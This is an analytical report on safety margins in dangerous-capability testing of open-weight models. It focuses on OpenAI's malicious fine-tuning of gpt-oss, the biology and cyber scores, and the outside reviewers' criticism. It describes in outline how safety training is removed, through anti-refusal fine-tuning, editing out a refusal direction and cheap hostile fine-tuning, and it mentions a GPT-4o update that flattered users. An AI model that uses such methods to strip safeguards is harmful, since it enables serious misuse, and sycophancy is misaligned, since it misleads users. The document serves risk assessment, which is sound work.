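# Safety margins for the gap between evaluators' fine-tuning and what determined attackers could achieve

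## Why a limited fine-tuning test can understate the danger

A safety margin is the distance an assessor requires between the dangerous ability measured in an AI model and the level that would make the model too dangerous to release. Before releasing a model, a developer may spend a few weeks and a limited budget training a copy to be as useful as possible for, say, making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, and then test how well the copy does. Assessors need a margin because an attacker may have years, more money, better data, or a technique that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. The assessor has to judge how much further an attacker could get than the developer did.

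The problem is sharpest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

### Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to a given input. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next.

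Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller scale, in which someone adjusts a model's finished weights using material they choose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts scored tasks, and the training makes whatever it did in its successful attempts more likely. Developers use both methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines to help with nerve agents.

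Anyone with the weights can repeat the developer's fine-tuning test, continue it for ten times as long, or train the model's refusals back out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty of managing the risk to people's ability to modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. It illustrates irreversibility with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

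Attackers can fine-tune closed models too, since some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, cites an experiment in which as few as ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training through OpenAI's own service. But a company that hosts the fine-tuning can at least watch its customers and cut them off.

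### Removing refusals and adding capability

Most developers of open-weight models have tested only the version they release. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public disclosures of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and found no sign that any of them had measured dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

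Testing only the released version of a model can understate the danger, because a model that refuses a question about anthrax scores zero on it whether or not it could have answered. Removing the refusals immediately exposes the knowledge behind them. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the amount of dangerous capability exposed this way grows with model size, so the released version's score becomes less informative as models become more worrying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats analysis of malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) here means further training, by an attacker or an evaluator imitating one, to raise a model's ability to help with serious harm.

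MFT can involve two different jobs. The first is anti-refusal training, which stops a model from declining harmful requests. It takes little training because the model can already answer questions and has to learn almost nothing except which ones to answer. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams attack them, the best fail after several hundred steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights). Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. Another method removes refusals without any training. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity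 in that direction.

Any plausible attacker can afford to remove a model's refusals, so it makes little sense to rely on the safety margin to account for their removal. An assessor can remove them first and then measure what the model can still do.

Making a model more willing to help is not enough if it cannot spot the mistake in a laboratory protocol. To add that capability, someone has to collect protocols with known mistakes, build a system that runs the model on them many thousands of times, and pay for the hardware. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing for this kind of training.

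It is hard to say how much protection that expense gives. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the training data is a real obstacle. Someone with no bad intentions may also do the expensive part. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study, gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model did not include that case.

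### The effort gap

Fine-tuning is one form of elicitation, which means any work that brings out a model's best performance on a task. Other forms include careful prompting, giving the model a command line or a web browser, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise one another. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, observes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious actors differ widely in their technical skill, their knowledge of the harmful domain and their access to computing power.

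The effort gap is the difference between the resources an evaluator used for elicitation and those an attacker could use. It covers several kinds of resources, not just money, and the evaluator has the advantage in some of them.

Compute is the easiest part of the gap between evaluators and attackers to measure. A developer that could afford to train the model has more hardware than almost anyone likely to misuse the model, but it may use very little of that hardware for a safety test. An outside assessor usually has much less hardware than the developer.

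Attackers nearly always have more time than developers, because they have no launch date to meet. Developers test on a release schedule. When METR and other reviewers proposed improvements to the gpt-oss test, OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days.

It is harder to say whether developers or attackers have the better data and expertise, because both training models and the dangerous field itself require them. A developer knows how to train models and has datasets for the purpose, including some that it never publishes. It is less likely to have people who have run a weapons programme or spent a career breaking into networks, or the records such people keep. A government or a large criminal group may have both the people and the records but be mediocre at training models.

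A single evaluator's test can understate the danger because the chance that someone succeeds grows with the number of independent attempts. Suppose any one competent team has a 5% chance of finding a recipe that makes a certain model dangerous. An evaluator that makes one attempt will probably find nothing. If 20 teams then try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real teams copy each other's published recipes, so their attempts are not independent and the true figure would be lower. With open weights, though, one success is enough, because the team that succeeds can post the result for everyone else.

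Attackers can also keep the downloaded weights and apply methods invented after release, which the evaluator could not have used. Casper and colleagues point out that fairly simple additions, such as fine-tuning on a few examples and having the model reason in repeated passes, have already raised models' performance well above what their developers advertised.

However, a developer can run the test with its own training system. OpenAI described the one it used on gpt-oss as "field-leading", and Wallace and colleagues trained with the same software that produces the company's reasoning models. Few attackers could match that at the time of release, so a test run this way could even overstate what a typical attacker would achieve in the first months. The advantage is unlikely to last, though, because good training software tends to become public.

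All of this depends on the attacker budget, meaning the compute, money, time, data and skill that the assessor assumes an attacker has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort possible misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users run whatever they can download. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine with public tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software agents around it, and well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data on the scale of a model developer. The top tier contains very few dangerous people, but weaker attackers can use what stronger ones produce. A professional team, for example, can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then run without any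 skill. For this reason Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight release by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. That seems right where an altered model is most of what the weaker attacker lacks, but it is less convincing where the attacker would still need a laboratory.

### From a score to a verdict

Let C(e) be the highest score anyone can get from the model on a given test of dangerous capability with effort e. Let T be the capability threshold, the score at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. Let E be the evaluator's effort and A the attacker's.

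What the assessor wants to know is whether C(A) is below T. Nobody can measure C(A) before release. The assessor measures C(E) instead, adds a safety margin M, and calls the model acceptable only if

C(E) + M < T.

M has to cover the elicitation gap, G = C(A) − C(E), the extra capability that results from the attacker's extra effort. If M is at least as large as G, a model that passes is safe from the assumed attacker, because C(A) = C(E) + G ≤ C(E) + M < T. If M is smaller than G, any model that scores at or above T − G but below T − M will pass the test, but the assumed attacker can still bring it to at least T.

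In an invented example, a test runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. The released model scores 20, mostly because it refuses. With refusals removed it scores 48, and after three weeks of fine-tuning it reaches 58. One assessor adds a margin of 5 points, gets 63, and approves the release. Another adds 15, gets 73, and blocks it. They agree on every measurement but disagree about G, which neither has observed. The first assessor was right if attackers would eventually get the model to 66, which is below the threshold, and the second was right if they would get it to 74.

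The algebra reduces effort to a single number e, which can't represent an evaluator who has more compute than an attacker but less data. A large effort gap also need not mean a large elicitation gap. If further training has stopped improving the score, an attacker with a hundred times the budget may gain only two points. The same gain in points can also take very different amounts of work. Going from 58 to 70 could take a weekend or several years, which is one reason some companies state their margins as multiples of training compute instead.

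### What each error costs

A developer that sets too small a margin releases a dangerous model. With open weights, the developer cannot undo the mistake by recalling or patching the copies, and cannot see who is using them. The assessed damage also depends on whether it is measured as marginal or absolute risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains marginal risk as what a release adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Absolute risk is the danger the model poses regardless of what else exists.

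Too large a margin blocks a useful model. According to Tse and colleagues, safety researchers then lose a model whose internals they can study, hospitals and other holders of sensitive data lose one they can run on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages lose one they can adapt. Some of this loss also reduces safety, because defenders use open models to look for flaws in their own software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that a ban on distribution doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability to fine-tuning, which also exists in closed models that offer fine-tuning as a service.

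Of the two errors, holding weights back is easier to undo, because a developer can publish them later but can never recall them once published. That favours a generous margin wherever the uncertainty is large and more testing would shrink it. It is a weaker argument for holding a model back indefinitely, since the people who would have used it lose its benefits for as long as the delay lasts. A developer can also release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it to a wider group through a hosted service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

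## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about 117 billion parameters, and an account of its attempt to make the model dangerous. It is the fullest published record of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before release. Wallace and colleagues ran the attack to find out how a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be dangerous would compare with models already available, and how much its scores could rise with better elicitation.

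OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The capability threshold that mattered for this release was "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat.

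OpenAI trained hostile versions of gpt-oss only for biology and cybersecurity. It skipped self-improvement because it judged gpt-oss far from High capability in that area and thought a little extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. Ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so OpenAI expected the elicitation gap to be small. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI did not do the fine-tuning needed to test it.

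### The assumed attacker

The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect data in the harmful field, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. The attacker lacks the expertise and compute to build a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch, so has to start from the downloaded weights.

The compute half of that explanation doesn't quite fit the assumed budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour rents for $2, that comes to $4.2 million, so an attacker at the upper end of the seven-figure budget could pay for the entire run once, if nothing went wrong. This attacker mainly lacks the staff, the data and the experience of earlier runs.

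It is also unclear how much of the assumed budget OpenAI spent on its own attack, because the company left cost estimates for later work.

### How OpenAI trained the hostile versions

The team started from a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b and relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. After light tuning of the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so an attacker could remove nearly all refusals with almost no loss of general ability.

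For biology, OpenAI combined the anti-refusal data with biology material. It also trained the model to search the web while reasoning, because its earlier work had found that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. The biology material came from public question sets, internal ones (including one built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific), and the data behind Deep Research, OpenAI's web research agent. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

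For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software, or cracks a code, to recover a hidden string of text. The model worked at a command line with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. OpenAI trained the model on the high-school, college and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test.

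OpenAI kept the resulting models to itself and published the method only in outline, to avoid handing attackers a recipe.

### Why the biology scores rose

Most of the biology evidence comes from four tests. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field share but papers leave out. Another asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, introduced in this study, asks similar questions about 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online.

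Wallace and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent:

| | Tacit knowledge | Long written answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
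| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert baseline is calculated differently across columns. For tacit knowledge, it is the score of the answers that experts most often chose. For TroubleshootingBench, it is the 80th percentile of expert scores, so about one expert in five did better.

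Most of the improvement came from the easier steps. Removing refusals raised the model's score on the long written answers from zero to 62.5%, about three times the expert score, without any biology training. Browsing then added more than 8 points on tacit knowledge. The biology training, which needed specialist data, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points depending on the test. On ProtocolQA, the test most like the planted-error data, all the steps together raised the score only 1.7 points above the released version's, or about two questions out of 108.

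The gain may have been small because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before release, leaving little room for improvement. Or the fine-tuning data may have been too limited. Wallace and colleagues describe it as relatively small-scale, with incomplete coverage of the relevant skills. They do not report a run with several times as much biology data, which would help to decide between these explanations.

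The fine-tuned model came close to o3 on two tests but fell well short on the two about laboratory mistakes, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge, the paper is inconsistent, with gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 in the text but 1.2 points behind in the plotted scores. OpenAI also puts o3 first in the model card. The discrepancy matters little, because some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide.

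OpenAI based its case that the marginal risk was small on comparisons with other open models. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, without any fine-tuning, scored higher than the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on the long written answers after testers used crafted prompts to get around their refusals. Kimi K2 scored within about a point of it on tacit knowledge. But gpt-oss led on the two protocol tests, and on TroubleshootingBench even the released version beat the other open models by a statistically significant amount. These were also the tests on which every model fell short of the experts, so gpt-oss improved on the other open models where they were weakest.

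That lead is probably exaggerated, though. OpenAI didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every rival model for harm, and it ran these three without a browser. With the same fine-tuning and a browser, they might have caught up.

The comparison also depended on its date, because the same gpt-oss scores would have looked like a bigger advance a few months earlier. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as the main model for comparison, but Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out during testing. Their scores confirmed the company's view that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

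SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. Across all of this work, it found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less detailed answers. So gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most of the evidence, but not clearly on these four tests.

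Wallace and colleagues also looked for hidden capability by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise its tacit-knowledge score. They checked separately whether limiting biology text in pretraining had held the model back. OpenAI had filtered out documents on hazardous topics and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not made the same cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet o4-mini did about as well on biology once its refusals were removed.

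The team infers that an attacker may not quickly gain much by adding biology text. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology datasets. The team did not put the filtered documents back, and acknowledges that this might have made the model more capable still, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

### Why the cybersecurity scores barely moved

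Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the hostile version scored 3 percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

The harder tests were five cyber ranges, emulated networks where the model must chain several steps together to complete an attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes with hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then. It is also hard to estimate a safety margin from a score of 0%, because a model that fails at the last step of an attack gets the same score as one that fails at the first. The score therefore doesn't show how much more training either would need.

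The two steps that helped most in biology, removing refusals and browsing, helped little in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts at the tasks, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches, misused its tools and ignored hints, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. These weaknesses affect any long task, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks. Fine-tuning on a few hundred security puzzles was unlikely to fix weaknesses that remained after that training.

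The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an internal precursor to o3. In a variant, gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. Separately, they had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best one. None of these methods added more than four points or brought gpt-oss level with o3. The team extrapolated that with retries alone, the model would need hundreds of attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

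Supervised training has helped other models much more than it helped gpt-oss. *Training Language Model Agents to Find* (2025) trained agents on just 486 verified solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and raised their scores by up to 11.6 points across three public benchmarks, including Cybench, which OpenAI used to decide when to stop training. Gpt-oss probably gained less because it had already learned most of what such examples teach. If so, a developer whose model has had less practice at long tasks should expect a larger elicitation gap, and can't use OpenAI's four points to estimate it.

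### o3 as the reference point

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues supported this conclusion by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, so it was presumably below High too.

In the notation C(E) + M < T, OpenAI measured C(E) and argued that it was below T, but gave no number for the safety margin M. Any margin consisted of how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell below o3, plus how far o3 fell below the High threshold.

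The gap between gpt-oss and o3 ranges from half a point to 11 points across the four biology tests. o3 was probably close to the High threshold, though that gap is harder to measure because OpenAI has not published the criteria for High. METR described o3 as close to the threshold and noted that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use, all but ProtocolQA. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a separate virology test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss.

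Comparing a new model with a reference model that OpenAI has already assessed lets evaluators use that earlier judgement without setting an exact score threshold for dangerous capability. This is useful because OpenAI's decisions about High capability draw on several kinds of evidence, including threat models and expert judgement, which no single score captures. Evaluators can also give both models the same tests and tools.

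A borderline result like "just below o3" was riskier for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model after release.

The expert baselines give a more direct estimate of the margin, though Wallace and colleagues don't do the calculation. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 10.7 points below it, after OpenAI's full procedure had raised its score by 2.7 points. On ProtocolQA, it was 25.8 points below the expert baseline after a gain of 1.7. To match the experts starting from the released weights, an attacker would need to gain about five times as many points as OpenAI did on TroubleshootingBench and about 16 times as many on ProtocolQA. This supports the release better than the comparison with o3 does, because it compares the remaining gap with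 what a serious attempt achieved.

The 10.7-point gap still isn't strong support, because it amounts to only five or six of the 52 TroubleshootingBench questions used for the comparison with experts. A better method could also raise the score in one jump rather than a point or two at a time. Most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so reaching the expert score would not itself show that a novice could make a pathogen.

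The comparison with o3 will also be of little use for stronger models, because it works only while the new model scores below one that the developer has already judged acceptable. SecureBio has since reported that frontier models have surpassed human-expert baselines in biology. A developer whose open-weight model beats o3 would have to argue directly about where the threshold lies.

### Where the assumed attacker is too strong or too weak

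For biology, most of the resources OpenAI assumed exceed those of the people it was worried about. OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do, and few novices have millions of dollars, a reinforcement-learning system or biology datasets from a frontier developer. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Assuming these resources makes more sense if a skilled group does the training and a novice downloads the result.

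In cybersecurity, the assumed attacker may be too weak. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm there to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their existing operations. Such groups can have records of real intrusions and know of flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered. OpenAI's training set was strong on cryptography puzzles but had no examples of such flaws.

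The model's tools were also basic, little more than a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better with software that tracked their progress and handed parts of the job to other agents. They also mention specialised security software and combining gpt-oss with other models as possible improvements. An attacker could add any of these without retraining the model, so this part of the gap takes little effort to close, and OpenAI could have narrowed it before release. In biology, gpt-oss is limited on laboratory problems that someone has to see, because it works only with text, but an attacker could pair it with a model that reads images.

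The assumed budget covers a large training effort, but not several years of work by many groups or methods invented after August 2025. A state could easily outspend it. But few attackers would spend years improving gpt-oss once stronger open-weight models were available. For a model that is soon overtaken, the first year or so after release probably matters most, and OpenAI's test is most convincing for that period. It is weaker evidence about a model that stays the best available for longer.

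### The 2026 version and later releases

Wallace and colleagues ended the study's 2025 abstract by saying that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead conclude that the release adds only a limited amount of harm.

The old wording described a company's decision, while the new wording is a claim about the model's effects, and only about its marginal risk. The team warned in the 2025 text that marginal comparisons can mislead, because a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High without any single release adding much.

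As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other exercise like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, so assessors had only one developer's results on one model and no comparable test of a model closer to the threshold.

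## What outside reviewers said about the gpt-oss study

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI invited three outside parties to criticise its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies AI agents that exploit software flaws. Others commented after the results were public. The most serious criticisms concern where the High threshold lies and how far a better-equipped attacker could get, both of which OpenAI left vague.

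### What the reviewers could see

METR did most of its review before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI sent it an early draft of the paper with results for o4-mini, the closed model on which it had first tried the method, along with transcripts from tests of that model and a detailed description of the training data and tasks. After a one-hour question-and-answer session with the reviewers, OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments with their recommendations in mind. METR later read the published paper to see which of its suggestions OpenAI had adopted. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

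OpenAI also required each recommendation to fit within 14 business days, concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and need only data that OpenAI could obtain. These terms ruled out slow improvements, such as spending months collecting a specialist dataset or watching novices work in a laboratory. A patient attacker has the advantage in that kind of work, so the review could close only a small part of the effort gap.

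METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. It reports that its conclusions stayed the same but that it made one material edit. Its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the mention. Readers can't see what changed between the draft and the paper on the point where METR was least satisfied.

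SecureBio tested gpt-oss itself, and OpenAI summarised the findings in its own documents. SecureBio had more independence when it tested a later OpenAI model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and described them in a full report of its own. SecureBio now applies published principles to every assessment, and these build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

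### The recommendations and OpenAI's responses

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for information and one suggested safeguard. It marked six as high-urgency.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that overestimated performance, reran every model, and added TroubleshootingBench |
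| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the laboratory protocols in which o3 had planted errors |
| Plot how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing at answering time | Published plots for one biology test and for the capture-the-flag challenges |
| State the compute, expertise and data assumed for low-resource attackers | Described its assumed attacker and left cost estimates for later |
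| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Reported scores for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR classed the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed.

The two ProtocolQA recommendations probably improved the study most. Since o3 had already beaten the experts on the other biology tests then in use, a faulty ProtocolQA score could have changed the study's conclusion. A low score would also have meant little if OpenAI had never trained the model for that kind of task. OpenAI credits the reviewers with prompting TroubleshootingBench and the extra training data on laboratory protocols.

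OpenAI's description of its attacker answers METR's question less completely. METR had asked about people with few resources, while Wallace and colleagues describe someone with a seven-figure computing budget. The study shows roughly what a rich attacker might achieve, but not how much of that someone could achieve with a few thousand dollars.

The published counts of adopted recommendations disagree. METR writes that, according to OpenAI's model card, the company adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five on elicitation, two on tests and one request for information. In the model card, nine is the number of urgent recommendations that OpenAI reports acting on, out of 12 across all three reviewers. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations overall.

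The recommendation about criteria may explain the difference. OpenAI lists it as implemented, but METR considers it only partially addressed and leaves it out of its total of eight. Including it gives nine. The model card's other totals are hard to match. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the overall total leaves five for the other reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the urgent total leaves six. The totals would be consistent if another reviewer marked as urgent something that METR had proposed with less urgency, or if OpenAI grouped the suggestions differently.

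OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from outside reviewers. METR considered all six of its recommendations at least partially addressed, so these three presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. The first was to have the model produce several candidate answers on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because it considered the test a unique safety signal. Dropping it would also have removed the test on which gpt-oss fell furthest short of the experts. The third was to measure what an attacker could do with open and closed models together.

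### The unpublished threshold

METR asked what would make a model High, for example which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits set in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

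Both answers can be true, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats test scores as indications and leaves the final decision to judgement. But nobody outside the company can check whether C(E) + M is below T without knowing T.

The expert baselines in OpenAI's model card show how much the missing details matter. On the tacit-knowledge test, the experts' most common answers scored 80%, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was 4.3 points below the first baseline and 12.7 points above the second. If OpenAI used the 80th percentile here, as it did for TroubleshootingBench, even the released gpt-oss would be above the baseline. On ProtocolQA, the model was 25.8 points below the higher published baseline but only 13.8 points below the other, the median expert.

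The number of tests a model must pass also matters. Gpt-oss beat the human baselines for long written answers and virology troubleshooting, but fell short of them on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. If High required beating the experts on all five tests, the model was well short of it. If three were enough, the result would depend on whether the baseline for tacit knowledge was 63% or 80%. OpenAI may have a sensible rule for combining the tests, but the size of its safety margin depends on that rule.

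The complaint is older than gpt-oss. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* criticised the company's tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, for revealing little about how close it was to a level that would require action. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

METR would prefer that developers publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It concedes that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. That would stop a developer from changing a threshold after seeing a score. It wouldn't ensure that the threshold was right, but it would let outsiders debate it.

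### Richer actors and released improvements

OpenAI did not ask METR whether someone with more resources than the assumed attacker could make gpt-oss dangerous, deliberately or by accident. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model and publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues accept that training a model for ordinary science can also give it dangerous abilities, so their threat model covers people with harmless motives, but it does not cover budgets larger than the one they assumed.

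Suppose a company spends $20 million making gpt-oss better at laboratory biology, then releases the new weights. For tens of dollars, an attacker can download them, remove the refusals, and have a model with far more biology training than OpenAI tested. The attacker budget for an open-weight model therefore has to include what other people are likely to spend on improvements they give away. A developer can't test those improvements before release, so its safety margin has to allow for them.

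Requiring developers to describe the attacker more fully could expose such omissions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes for developers to specify before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The attributes are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description gives no time horizon or team size, which Zhang's scheme would have made obvious. The scheme might still have missed the start-up, because the start-up is not an adversary.

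### More attempts at each question

METR asked for plots of inference-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation while it answers, for instance by letting it try many times. An attacker can do this without retraining the model. METR credits OpenAI with a plot for one evaluation, which is right for biology but undercounts cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues also plotted scores against the number of attempts and the number of options considered at each step.

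The biology plot covers only the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. Answers are harder to combine on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the model writes its own. Wallace and colleagues say that having another model judge the answers might raise performance. They published no such plot for the two protocol tests, even though the case for a comfortable margin in biology depends mostly on them.

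This omission may matter less than it seems. Fifty suggestions for fixing a failed experiment are of limited use to a novice who can't tell which is right, and testing each in a laboratory takes time and materials. In cybersecurity, an attacker often finds out immediately whether an attempt worked. gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts on each professional challenge. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The same curve can therefore justify different margins for different attacks.

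### Whether the tests ruled out High

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most detailed independent reading of the biology results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He thought the elicitation was reasonable for a low or moderate effort, meaning one without a substantial research programme on eliciting biological ability, and he approved of the choice of outside experts. But he did not accept that the tests ruled out High. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3.

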